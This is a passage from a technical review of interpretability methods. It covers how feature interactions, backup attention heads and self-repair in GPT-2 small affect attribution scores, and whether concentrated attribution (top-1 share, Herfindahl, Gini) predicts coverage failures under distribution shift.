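Interactions also matter when researchers choose which features to study. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) worked with cross-layer transcoders for two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Thousands of features are active on a typical prompt, and having another model describe each one costs money. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the features with an adapted form of attribution patching and kept only the K highest-scoring ones on each prompt.

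A feature can fall just below the cutoff because it does little alone, even though it matters in combination. To keep such features from being missed, Chen and colleagues paired each feature near the cutoff with eight features safely above it. For each pair, they measured the interaction in a corrupted run with no other features restored. They gave each feature near the cutoff a bonus based on its median interaction, but only if the median was positive.

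One feature rescued this way fires on words that start with J. It had a positive interaction of about 0.16 with a feature for given names, which suggests that the model combines the first letter with other evidence that a word is a name. It had a negative interaction of about −0.38 with a feature for "Jacob". Both features carry evidence for the same word, so restoring one adds less when the other has already been restored. A Shapley calculation for these two alone would subtract half of the overlap from each feature's separate effect. The bonus ignores negative interactions, so the method can keep two features that largely duplicate each other.

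Chen and colleagues evaluated the selected features by the KL divergence between the reduced model's next-token predictions and the original's, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. They used two tasks, IOI and completing the documentation of Python functions. For comparison, they also ranked features by actually patching them one at a time.

| Task and model | K = 50: gradients | K = 50: with pairs | K = 50: patching | K = 200: gradients | K = 200: with pairs | K = 200: patching |
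|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Python, Llama | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Python, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

With 50 features, scoring pairs reduced the divergence on IOI by about 8% to 10%. This matched the result of choosing 75 features by gradients alone, so there were a third fewer features to describe. With 200 features, the benefit almost disappeared, because the features near the cutoff contributed little. Even the better set of 50 restored only about a third of the logit difference on IOI, so the explanation was still very incomplete.

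Patching one feature at a time was competitive for K = 50, and slightly better than pairs for IOI in Gemma, but it hardly improved with more features. Of the 4,000 to 5,000 features active on a prompt, only about 185 in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when Chen and colleagues patched them alone. They attribute this to other features compensating for the missing one. All the remaining features had a score of 0, so any selection among them was random.

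## Redundant and backup components

Ablating one component at a time gives a score near 0 both to components that do nothing and to components whose work another can do. Researchers disagree about how language models make up for a missing component. Some think backup components are idle until the main ones fail. Others think the apparent backups counteract the main components all the time, and stop when the main components are removed.

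### Overdetermination and preemption

An effect is *overdetermined* if it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. The two sparks on dry grass were one example, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* gives another. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Testing the throws one at a time again finds no cause.

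Mueller describes how this could happen in a network. Two neurons feed into a third, whose activation has a ceiling. If either neuron alone brings the third close to the ceiling, removing one of them changes very little. The two neurons may still have different functions. One might detect words about geography and the other words about politics, but both would help to predict the name of a country. Testing with more varied prompts could distinguish them.

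*Preemption* is a similar case in which only one of the causes produces the effect. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, and Billy's arrives a moment later and hits nothing. The backup heads in GPT-2 small resemble Billy's rock. However, both versions of the story have the same value function, the OR game, because the bottle shatters whenever at least one child throws. Suzy and Billy therefore get Shapley values of ½ each, even when Billy's rock never touches the bottle.

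Preemption is easier to discover than simultaneous causation. If the backup restores only part of the behaviour, ablation still finds the main component, and researchers can then remove it and see what else becomes important. With simultaneous causes, researchers have no such starting point and may need to search over groups of components. Mueller also recommends activating inactive components. If activating one produces the behaviour, it is a possible cause even when ablating it has no effect. Denoising applies the same test to pairs of matched prompts.

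According to Mueller, nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Components with similar functions usually add to one another's effects, so removing any of them causes some measurable loss. But single ablations can still miss components, and if models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, explanations will omit those kinds more often.

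### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that gives credit to redundant causes. A cause's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

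The same definition applies to the games from earlier sections. For the elections, the players in the Shapley calculation are the winner's supporters, and removing a player means switching that supporter's vote.

| Game | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| AND, two features | 1 each | ½ each |
| OR, two features | ½ each | ½ each |
| Circuit with a backup: signal, name mover, backup | 1, ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
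| Election won 6–5 | 1 each | 1/6 each |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |

Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility distinguishes the AND game from the OR game, and a value of 1 always means that a feature is necessary. Responsibility can also measure fault tolerance. If no component has a responsibility above ⅓, any two can fail together without changing the outcome.

However, responsibility doesn't divide a total among the features, since the values in the circuit with a backup add up to 2. It also depends only on the smallest change that makes a feature decisive, so a feature that matters in one unusual coalition can score as high as one that matters in many. The outcome must be yes-or-no, so a continuous measure such as the logit difference needs a threshold. Finding the smallest change is also NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

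In cases of preemption, the result can depend heavily on which events the analyst includes. If the model of the situation contains only the two throws, Suzy and Billy each have a responsibility of ½. If it also includes whether each rock hits the bottle, Chockler and Halpern allow those events to be held as they actually happened. Billy's rock did not hit, and with that fact held fixed, whether the bottle breaks depends only on Suzy's throw. Her responsibility is then 1 and Billy's is 0.

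One might object that in this test Billy throws accurately and still misses. If the analyst rules out such situations, Suzy's responsibility is again ½. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for what is normal or typical. In a network, removing the main component while holding its backup at the activation it had in the intact model is equivalent to making Billy miss. This combination is just as artificial, but it measures how much of the behaviour survives only because the backup responds.

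### Early evidence of self-repair

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered were an early example of what researchers now call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues saw layers compensate for one another in the language model Chinchilla 7B and named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found late MLP layers that make the most probable token less likely.

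*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a 2024 study of self-repair by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda as the most systematic to date. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced part of it to normalisation, because removing a component changes the number by which the model divides everything else in the residual stream. They traced another part to a few late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and oppose it less when it is removed.

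Callum McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0), suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. If another head stops promoting a token such as "Mary", L10H7 stops suppressing it, which restores some of the token's lost logit. L10H7 is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

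### Noising, denoising and a single head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far redundancy distorts the scores of individual heads. Each score comes from a two-player game, in which the players are the head and everything else in the residual stream at that point, including the output of other heads in the layer. As in any such game, the noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction, and the Shapley value is the average of the two effects.

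Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that had three unrelated names. The Shapley values in the last column follow from their results.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Shapley, head against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | +1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | +0.31 |
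| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | +0.60 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | +0.30 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | +0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | +0.55 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | −1.43 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head, but removing it from an intact run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. L9H6 ranks even lower under noising, because removing it slightly improves the model's answers. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

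Denoising misses other heads, such as L5H5, which helps to signal which name occurs twice. Noising ranks this head second, but restoring it alone has almost no effect. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal to avoid one of them can't bring back the other.

L9H9 and L5H5 both receive substantial credit under the Shapley value. But each value in the last column comes from a separate game between one head and its surroundings, so the values can't be added up across heads. A single game among all 144 heads could divide the credit differently, because it would also include coalitions in which only some of the other heads are present. The figures are also averages, and the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

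### Curvature and the choice of prompts

Noising and denoising apply the same change to a head's output from two different starting points. They disagree only if the model's response to that change depends on the rest of the stream. Let Ψ be the logit difference as a function of the stream, δ_M the difference in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the difference in everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

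|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ),

where the double bars are the lengths of the vectors. The largest curvature is the greatest rate at which the slope of Ψ changes in any direction, anywhere in the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the clean, corrupted, noising and denoising runs.

The bound follows because the noising and denoising effects are both integrals of the slope of Ψ along δ_M. Their difference comes from the change in that slope along δ_B, which a second derivative measures. Averaging this second derivative over the parallelogram gives the interaction exactly, and replacing the average with its largest possible value gives the bound.

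Prompts that differ very little should therefore produce small interactions and similar rankings. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the noising and denoising effects of all heads in a model.

| Task and difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular or plural noun | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
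| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Choosing similar prompts makes the two methods agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. If the two names are swapped, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition signal the same thing in both. Noising then ranks all four induction heads, including L5H5, outside the top 26.

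Interactions are also rare in some of the artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. The program Tracr compiles readable code into transformers that keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001. A method that works on these models may still fail when components are redundant.

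### Which heads can replace which

A head's interaction with everything else doesn't identify which components are responsible for it. To find them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads in pairs and groups from the intact model. Their "cross-interaction" is positive when each component matters more without the other. The figures here use the opposite sign, as in the rest of this report, so redundancy is negative.

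Three of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, barely interact with the three name movers. The interactions are at most 0.02 in size, so removing these heads has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. All three have negative interactions with the rest of the model as a whole, but these must come from components other than the name movers. L10H2 does behave like a backup. Its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are missing, an interaction of −0.26.

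The effect of the negative name mover L10H7 changes more than that of any backup. Removing it from the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, so the head works against the right answer there. Once the name movers are missing, removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so it now supports the right answer.

A negative interaction does not always mean that one component can replace another. L10H7 also has an interaction of −0.63 with the S-inhibition head L8H6, because L8H6 makes the right answer more likely and so gives L10H7 more to suppress. Without L8H6, L10H7 suppresses the right answer only half as much.

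Removing a larger group of heads can have a smaller effect than removing only some of them. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. With the circuit intact, replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. After the circuit's heads had been replaced, the other heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, so replacing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

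Redundancy also appeared in the year-completion task, where earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers mostly as a chain. Ablating the second layer alone lowered the score by 0.37 and ablating the third alone by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11. The two layers can partly replace each other, so the separate ablations understate how much the model depends on them.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

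*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for finding backup components. The researcher names a set of main components, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components missing, and ranks the heads by how much larger their effect is in the second case. Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability.

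They justify the second ablation with an idealised backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main components are present and b is 1 if the backup is. This is the OR game again, so in the intact model, ablating a perfect backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, just as for an irrelevant head. When q = 0, the backup determines the whole output. In general, the change in a head's effect when other components are removed equals the sum of all its interactions with them, including those that involve several at once. Obtaining this sum takes only two measurements per head.

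In GPT-2 small, setting the outputs of the three name mover heads to zero lowered the average logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then tested whether their ranking could pick out the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.941. The best attribution method applied to the intact model, Kramár and colleagues' corrected version of attribution patching, achieved 0.665.

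The intact model contains better clues to which heads are backups than that comparison suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts gave an AUROC of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. Because so few heads are backups, the AUROC can be high even with many errors at the top of the list, and only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

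A control experiment supports the claim that the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage done by removing them and in how much their removal changed the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of about 0.40.

They also prevented the backup heads from responding to the loss of the name movers, the equivalent of making Billy's rock miss. With the name movers missing, they held the eight documented backups at their activations from the intact model, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90. These heads therefore help to preserve the behaviour by responding to the loss. But fixing heads chosen because their output follows that of the name movers lowered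 it by even more, 1.97, so a large drop doesn't show that a method has found exactly the right heads.

The backups account for only about half of the compensation. Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's output directly favours the right name over the wrong one. Removing the name movers took away 2.52 units of this support. The eight backups' support rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads, which together had favoured the wrong name, went from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.17.

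The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to repair, although 11 of the 12 correlations were positive. In eight other language models, the method found more useful additions to a circuit than random choice did, but taking each model's next-strongest induction heads did at least as well in three of them.

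### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair usually doesn't require a backup component to switch on. In their view, some components always counteract a main component in proportion to its signal. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, which appears as compensation in an ablation study.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in only one fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They call these neurons the *core*.

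Instead of removing the core, they varied its signal in steps. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, and let m be the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. Setting the activation to v gives a *dose* of

λ = (v − m)/(a − m).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the right answer. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line, which they call an affine law:

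contribution = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ is negative for a *counterweight*, which opposes the core, and positive for a *relay*, which passes its signal on. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B has an own contribution of about −0.22 and a slope of −0.73. It therefore contributes −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at a dose of 0, and +0.51 at a dose of −1. The neuron itself hasn't changed, but a researcher who compared only the intact model with a dose of 0 would conclude that it had made up for 0.73 of the loss.

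Ahmad and colleagues studied directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion depends on how they chose the directions, so it isn't an estimate for the whole model.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, which is better evidence that the response is gradual than that it is exactly straight. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, and a curve through the three original points was more accurate still. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

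The weights partly indicate how strong a connection is. The slope tended to be steeper when a core neuron's output direction more closely matched a later unit's input direction, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't show whether the later unit is a counterweight or a relay.

On this account, the usual ablation methods all apply a dose that the experimenter hasn't chosen. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 for the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation averages out to a dose near 0 if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But when the two activations in a pair are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose, and the largest in the study was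 5.1. Resample ablation gives a dose near 1 if the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind. Some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair could therefore come from uncontrolled doses.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Each sentence's partner was the same sentence with the two names swapped. Of the ten later-layer heads they studied, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. One was L10H7, another was the third name mover, and the other five were heads that Ahmad and colleagues label as backups. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as any other.

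### Where the accounts conflict

A dormant backup and a permanent counterweight can behave alike. In Gong and colleagues' idealised example, the backup's contribution is 1 − q, a straight line with a slope of −1. In general, a counterweight looks dormant if its own contribution cancels its opposition to the core, so that own + γ = 0. The two accounts make different predictions only if a backup stays inactive until the main signal falls below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues agree that such a component would be a counterexample, and their results don't rule one out.

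Gong and colleagues' data show no sign of a threshold. When they reduced the name movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the output of the documented backups grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. These steps are nearly equal, as expected if the slope is fixed. But the figures are averages over heads and prompts, and many abrupt switches at different levels can produce a smooth average. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of prompts.

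The results for individual heads allow a more direct comparison. The first two columns of figures give Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of each head's noising effect, with and without the three name movers. The last column gives Ahmad and colleagues' slopes.

| Head | Name movers present | Name movers missing | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
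| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 (backup) | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012, not reliable |
| L11H9 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| L10H10 (backup) | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 (backup) | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004, not reliable |
| L9H0 (backup) | −0.02 | −0.02 | not measurable |

The three heads that change most have the three steepest slopes, in the same order. Two of them oppose the right answer until the name movers are removed and then support it, as the dose account predicts for strong counterweights. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 barely respond in either study. L9H0 is in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9, so its output can't depend on theirs. Yet all three count as correct answers in Gong and colleagues' test, because Wang and colleagues had listed them as backups.

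The results for L10H6 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup, whose direct support for the right name rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are missing. But in the dose experiment, its slope was indistinguishable from zero.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain such disagreements:

| Study | Heads disturbed | Replacement | What counts as a response |
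|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three name movers | Average over prompts with other names | Change in direct effect on the logit difference |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Three name movers | Activation from a prompt with other names | Change in total effect on the logit difference |
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers | Zero | Growth in the size of the total effect on all logits |
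| Ahmad and colleagues | L9H6 and L9H9 | Steps toward a prompt with the names swapped | Change in total effect on the logit difference |

A head's direct effect can grow while its total effect stays the same, if later heads such as the second negative name mover cancel the increase. This could be why Wang and colleagues listed L10H10 and L10H1 as backups. Gong and colleagues' measure has no sign and covers every token, so a head can score high without making "Mary" more likely. In the dose experiment, the third name mover stayed in place and could also respond to the change, which may have left less for L10H6 to compensate for.

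The type of replacement probably matters less for Gong and colleagues' ranking, since three alternatives to zero ablation all gave an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The documented backups also kept about 80% of their growth when they held the model's normalisation fixed, so normalisation isn't the main explanation either. To find out whether any head has a threshold, researchers could weaken all three name movers in small steps and record each backup's total effect on individual prompts instead of averaging across them.

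## Whether concentrated reliance predicts brittleness

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt that concentrated reliance predicts brittleness in general, since removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Still, if one feature gets most of the credit for a behaviour, the behaviour seems likely to fail when that feature is disrupted, and a model that spreads its reliance over a hundred features seems safer. If this were true in general, developers could predict which models will break by measuring how unequal the shares are.

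### Measures of concentration

Measures of concentration need shares that are positive and add up to 1. Researchers usually take the absolute value of each attribution and divide it by the total:

p(i) = |φ(i)| / Σ |φ(j)|.

They then summarise the shares in one of several ways:

- The *top-1 share* is the largest p(i).
- The *Herfindahl index*, which economists use for market concentration, is Σ p(i)². It equals 1 if one feature has all the credit and 1/n if n features have equal shares.
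- The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 when a few features out of many have all the credit. If p(1) is the smallest share and p(n) the largest, it equals [n + 1 − 2 Σ (n + 1 − i) p(i)] / n.
- *Entropy* is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measured in bits. It falls as credit becomes more concentrated.

The *effective number of features* is the number of equal shares that would give the same score. It is 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, or 2 to the power of the entropy.

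Suppose four features have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The table also gives the scores after two changes to the list of features, neither of which alters the model. One splits the first feature into two with shares of 0.3 each, and the other adds four features with no credit.

| | Original four | First feature split | Four unused features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
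| Herfindahl index | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Effective number (Herfindahl) | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.57 | 2.17 | 1.57 |
| Effective number (entropy) | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Feature splitting makes reliance look more evenly spread on every measure, so a dictionary with more of it can make the same model seem safer. Unused features greatly raise the Gini index but leave the other measures unchanged. If only the original four features had credit in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 12,288 features, the Gini index would be 0.9998.

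The measures can also rank two models differently. The top-1 share is 0.5 if two features have half the credit each, and also if one feature has half and ten others have 5% each. The Herfindahl index is 0.5 in the first case and 0.275 in the second.

### Equal concentration, unequal fragility

Concentration has the same problems as the attributions it summarises, including dependence on the choice of baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), the top-1 share is 0.5 with a baseline of (0, 0) and 0.6 with a baseline of (1, 1). With a baseline of (2, 0) it is 1, because x₁ already equals its baseline and gets no credit.

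Taking absolute values also hides opposing effects. If one feature adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 4, their shares are 5/9 and 4/9. Removing the second feature would strengthen the behaviour, yet its share makes the behaviour look reliant on it. The top-1 share also depends on whether the researcher averages over prompts before or after taking absolute values. Suppose one feature adds 1 on every prompt, while another adds 1 on half of them and subtracts 1 on the rest. The top-1 share is 1 if the researcher averages first, because the second feature's effects cancel, and ½ if they take absolute values first.

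Interactions between features are the biggest problem for predicting brittleness from concentration. An AND game and an OR game with ten features have the same Shapley values, so any measure of concentration computed from those values gives both games the same score. Yet the behaviour fails if any one feature is removed from the AND game, and survives the removal of any nine from the OR game. Backups can also make a robust model look concentrated. If an attribution method credits only the head that currently produces the behaviour, that head gets a share of 1, even if an idle backup would replace it.

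A feature's share of the credit equals the loss from removing it only when the features' effects are additive. Even then, more concentrated credit doesn't mean greater losses on average. If one of n features fails, each is equally likely to be the one, and all their effects are positive, the average loss is 1/n of the behaviour, however the credit is divided. Concentration does change the range of outcomes. With the four features above, the average loss is 25%, but there is a one in four chance of losing 60%.

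Whether concentration is dangerous therefore depends on which features fail. In a *distribution shift*, the model receives data unlike its training data, and circumstances determine which features fail. In an adversarial attack, someone changes the input to do as much harm as possible. Internal damage means that parts of the network stop working or someone removes them. Researchers have studied all three, mostly in separate fields.

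### Distribution shift

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether concentration is a warning sign. It studies *conformal prediction*, in which a classifier gives a set of labels that should include the right one a chosen fraction of the time, here 90%.

To build these sets, a researcher runs the classifier on calibration examples with known labels. Each example's score is the sum of the predicted probabilities from the most probable label down to the right one. The researcher then finds the threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new example, the set contains every label that would score within the threshold if it were the right one. *Coverage* is the fraction of sets that contain the right label. It should stay near 90% if new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration examples,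 but a distribution shift removes this guarantee.

Lee used eight classification tasks from records of a supply chain. For each task, Lee trained 50 models on data from before February 2020 with LightGBM, a program that builds gradient-boosted trees. Lee used data from February to July 2020 for calibration and data from later in the COVID-19 pandemic for testing. Lee calculated the top-1 share from average absolute SHAP values on the calibration data, so it was available before the test.

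| What the model predicts | Top-1 share | Top two together | Fall in coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 78.1% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 77.5% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 65.9% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 77.0% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 42.3% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 46.9% | 10.6 |
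| Delivery terms, per sale | 23.7% | 47.2% | 8.5 |

The rank correlation between the top-1 share and the fall in coverage was 0.833 (p = 0.010). Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results correlated at most 0.19 with the fall in coverage. In a comparison using only 2018 and 2019 data, coverage fell by at most 2 points, so the large falls required an unusual change in conditions.

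The other measures of concentration predicted brittleness less well. The correlation was 0.619 for the Herfindahl index, 0.571 for entropy and 0.500 for the Gini index, and none of these was statistically significant. Lee concludes that the danger comes from a single dominant feature, not from unequal shares in general. Eight tasks are too few to establish this, because a rank correlation over eight tasks has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Much of the gap between the measures also comes from one task, the sales office.

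Choosing the best of several measures also makes a chance result more likely. Lee corrects for trying five measures, which raises the p-value for the top-1 share to 0.050, but considers the correction too strict because the top-1 share was the natural first choice. The paper reports correlations for eight measures, and the same correction for all eight would raise the p-value to 0.08.

Lee then added eight datasets from other domains, and the correlation over all 16 tasks was 0.853 (p < 0.001). This result is only partly independent of the earlier one, because half of the 16 tasks are the original ones. Four of the new datasets were also controls with no real shift, so their coverage should have held regardless of concentration. All four happened to have top-1 shares below 31%.

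That leaves four new datasets with a real shift. A model that classified forest types had a top-1 share of 49.8% and lost 81.8 points of coverage in a new area, as the hypothesis predicts. Models stayed reliable on two datasets where concentration was low. The fourth dataset, on network attacks, had a top-1 share of only 21.1%, but coverage fell by 15.9 points on average, with results ranging from a slight gain to a loss of 73.5 points.

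The number of possible labels could also explain the fall in coverage, since the two had a correlation of 0.743 in the original eight tasks. Controlling for the number of labels lowered the correlation between concentration and the fall in coverage to 0.629, which was no longer significant. Over all 16 tasks, that correlation was 0.771 with the same control, and the number of labels had no separate effect.

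### False alarms and other kinds of model

Lee proposes a top-1 share above 40% as a provisional warning. Six of the 16 tasks exceeded it, and five of those lost more than 15 points of coverage. The sixth, the sales office, was a false alarm, where one of the important features, the sales organisation, kept many of the same values after the shift. The shipping point is borderline because its average loss was 18.5 points but its median loss was only 1.2. Most of its 50 models stayed reliable, and a few failed badly. Lee calls it a false alarm in the text but counts it as a correct warning in the tables.

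Another dataset with only three labels had a top-1 share of 48.9%, but its coverage rose by 7 points. Lee leaves it out of the main analysis because prediction sets behave differently with so few labels. Including it lowers the correlation from 0.853 to 0.654.

On two of the tasks with the worst failures, shipping conditions and sales group, the main feature was the sales document number. New documents get new numbers, so only about 2% of the values overlapped between training and test data. An engineer could have spotted this by asking whether the top feature would keep its meaning, without measuring its exact share of the credit.

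The relationship was also much weaker for other kinds of model. On the original eight tasks, the correlation was 0.667 for CatBoost and 0.548 for XGBoost, two other programs for gradient-boosted trees. It was 0.30 for random forests, which average many independently trained trees, and 0.43 for a small neural network. None of these correlations was statistically significant. The CatBoost model for shipping conditions had a top-1 share of 53.7% but lost only 1.1 points.

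The neural network had top-1 shares of about 28% on the sales group and payment terms, but lost 78 and 61 points. Lee suggests that it was sensitive to changes in many features at once, so low concentration didn't make it safe. The comparison isn't exact, because the network's shares came from shuffling one feature at a time instead of from SHAP, but the result is still a reason to be wary of applying the 40% rule to neural networks.

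### A theorem about dominant features

Lee also proves that concentration worsens a limit on coverage, under three assumptions about a classifier with K labels, where K is at least 3:

- The predicted probability of label y is C · g(y) + (1 − C) · h(y), where g depends only on the dominant feature, h depends only on the other features, and C is the concentration.
- After the shift, g gives the right label a probability of at most ε, which is smaller than 1/K.
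- The relation between h's predictions and the right labels stays the same.

The right label's total probability is then at most Cε + (1 − C)h, where h now stands for the probability that the other features give it. The example's score is 1 minus the combined probability of all labels that rank below the right one. There are at most K − 1 of these, and each is less probable than the right label, so

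score ≥ 1 − (K − 1)[Cε + (1 − C)h].

With four labels, ε = 0 and h = 0.3, this lower limit is 0.28 when C = 0.2 and 0.64 when C = 0.6. A higher score is more likely to exceed the threshold, and exceeding it excludes the right label from the set. On average, the limit rises with C whenever the other features give the right label a higher probability than ε.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only the dominant feature fails. If the other features failed instead, putting more weight on the dominant one would protect the model. So the theorem explains why relying on document numbers was dangerous, but not why concentrated reliance should be dangerous in general. Its C is also a weight on probabilities, whereas the measured share comes from SHAP values on a logarithmic scale. Lee therefore treats the theorem as support only for the direction of the effect.

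### Why adversarial training concentrates credit

*Adversarial training* shows a model inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes, so that it learns to resist them. For images, the attacker can usually change every pixel by up to a small amount ε. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that this training also concentrates attributions on fewer pixels. They found the effect with both integrated gradients and an approximation of SHAP, and welcomed it because shorter explanations are easier to read.

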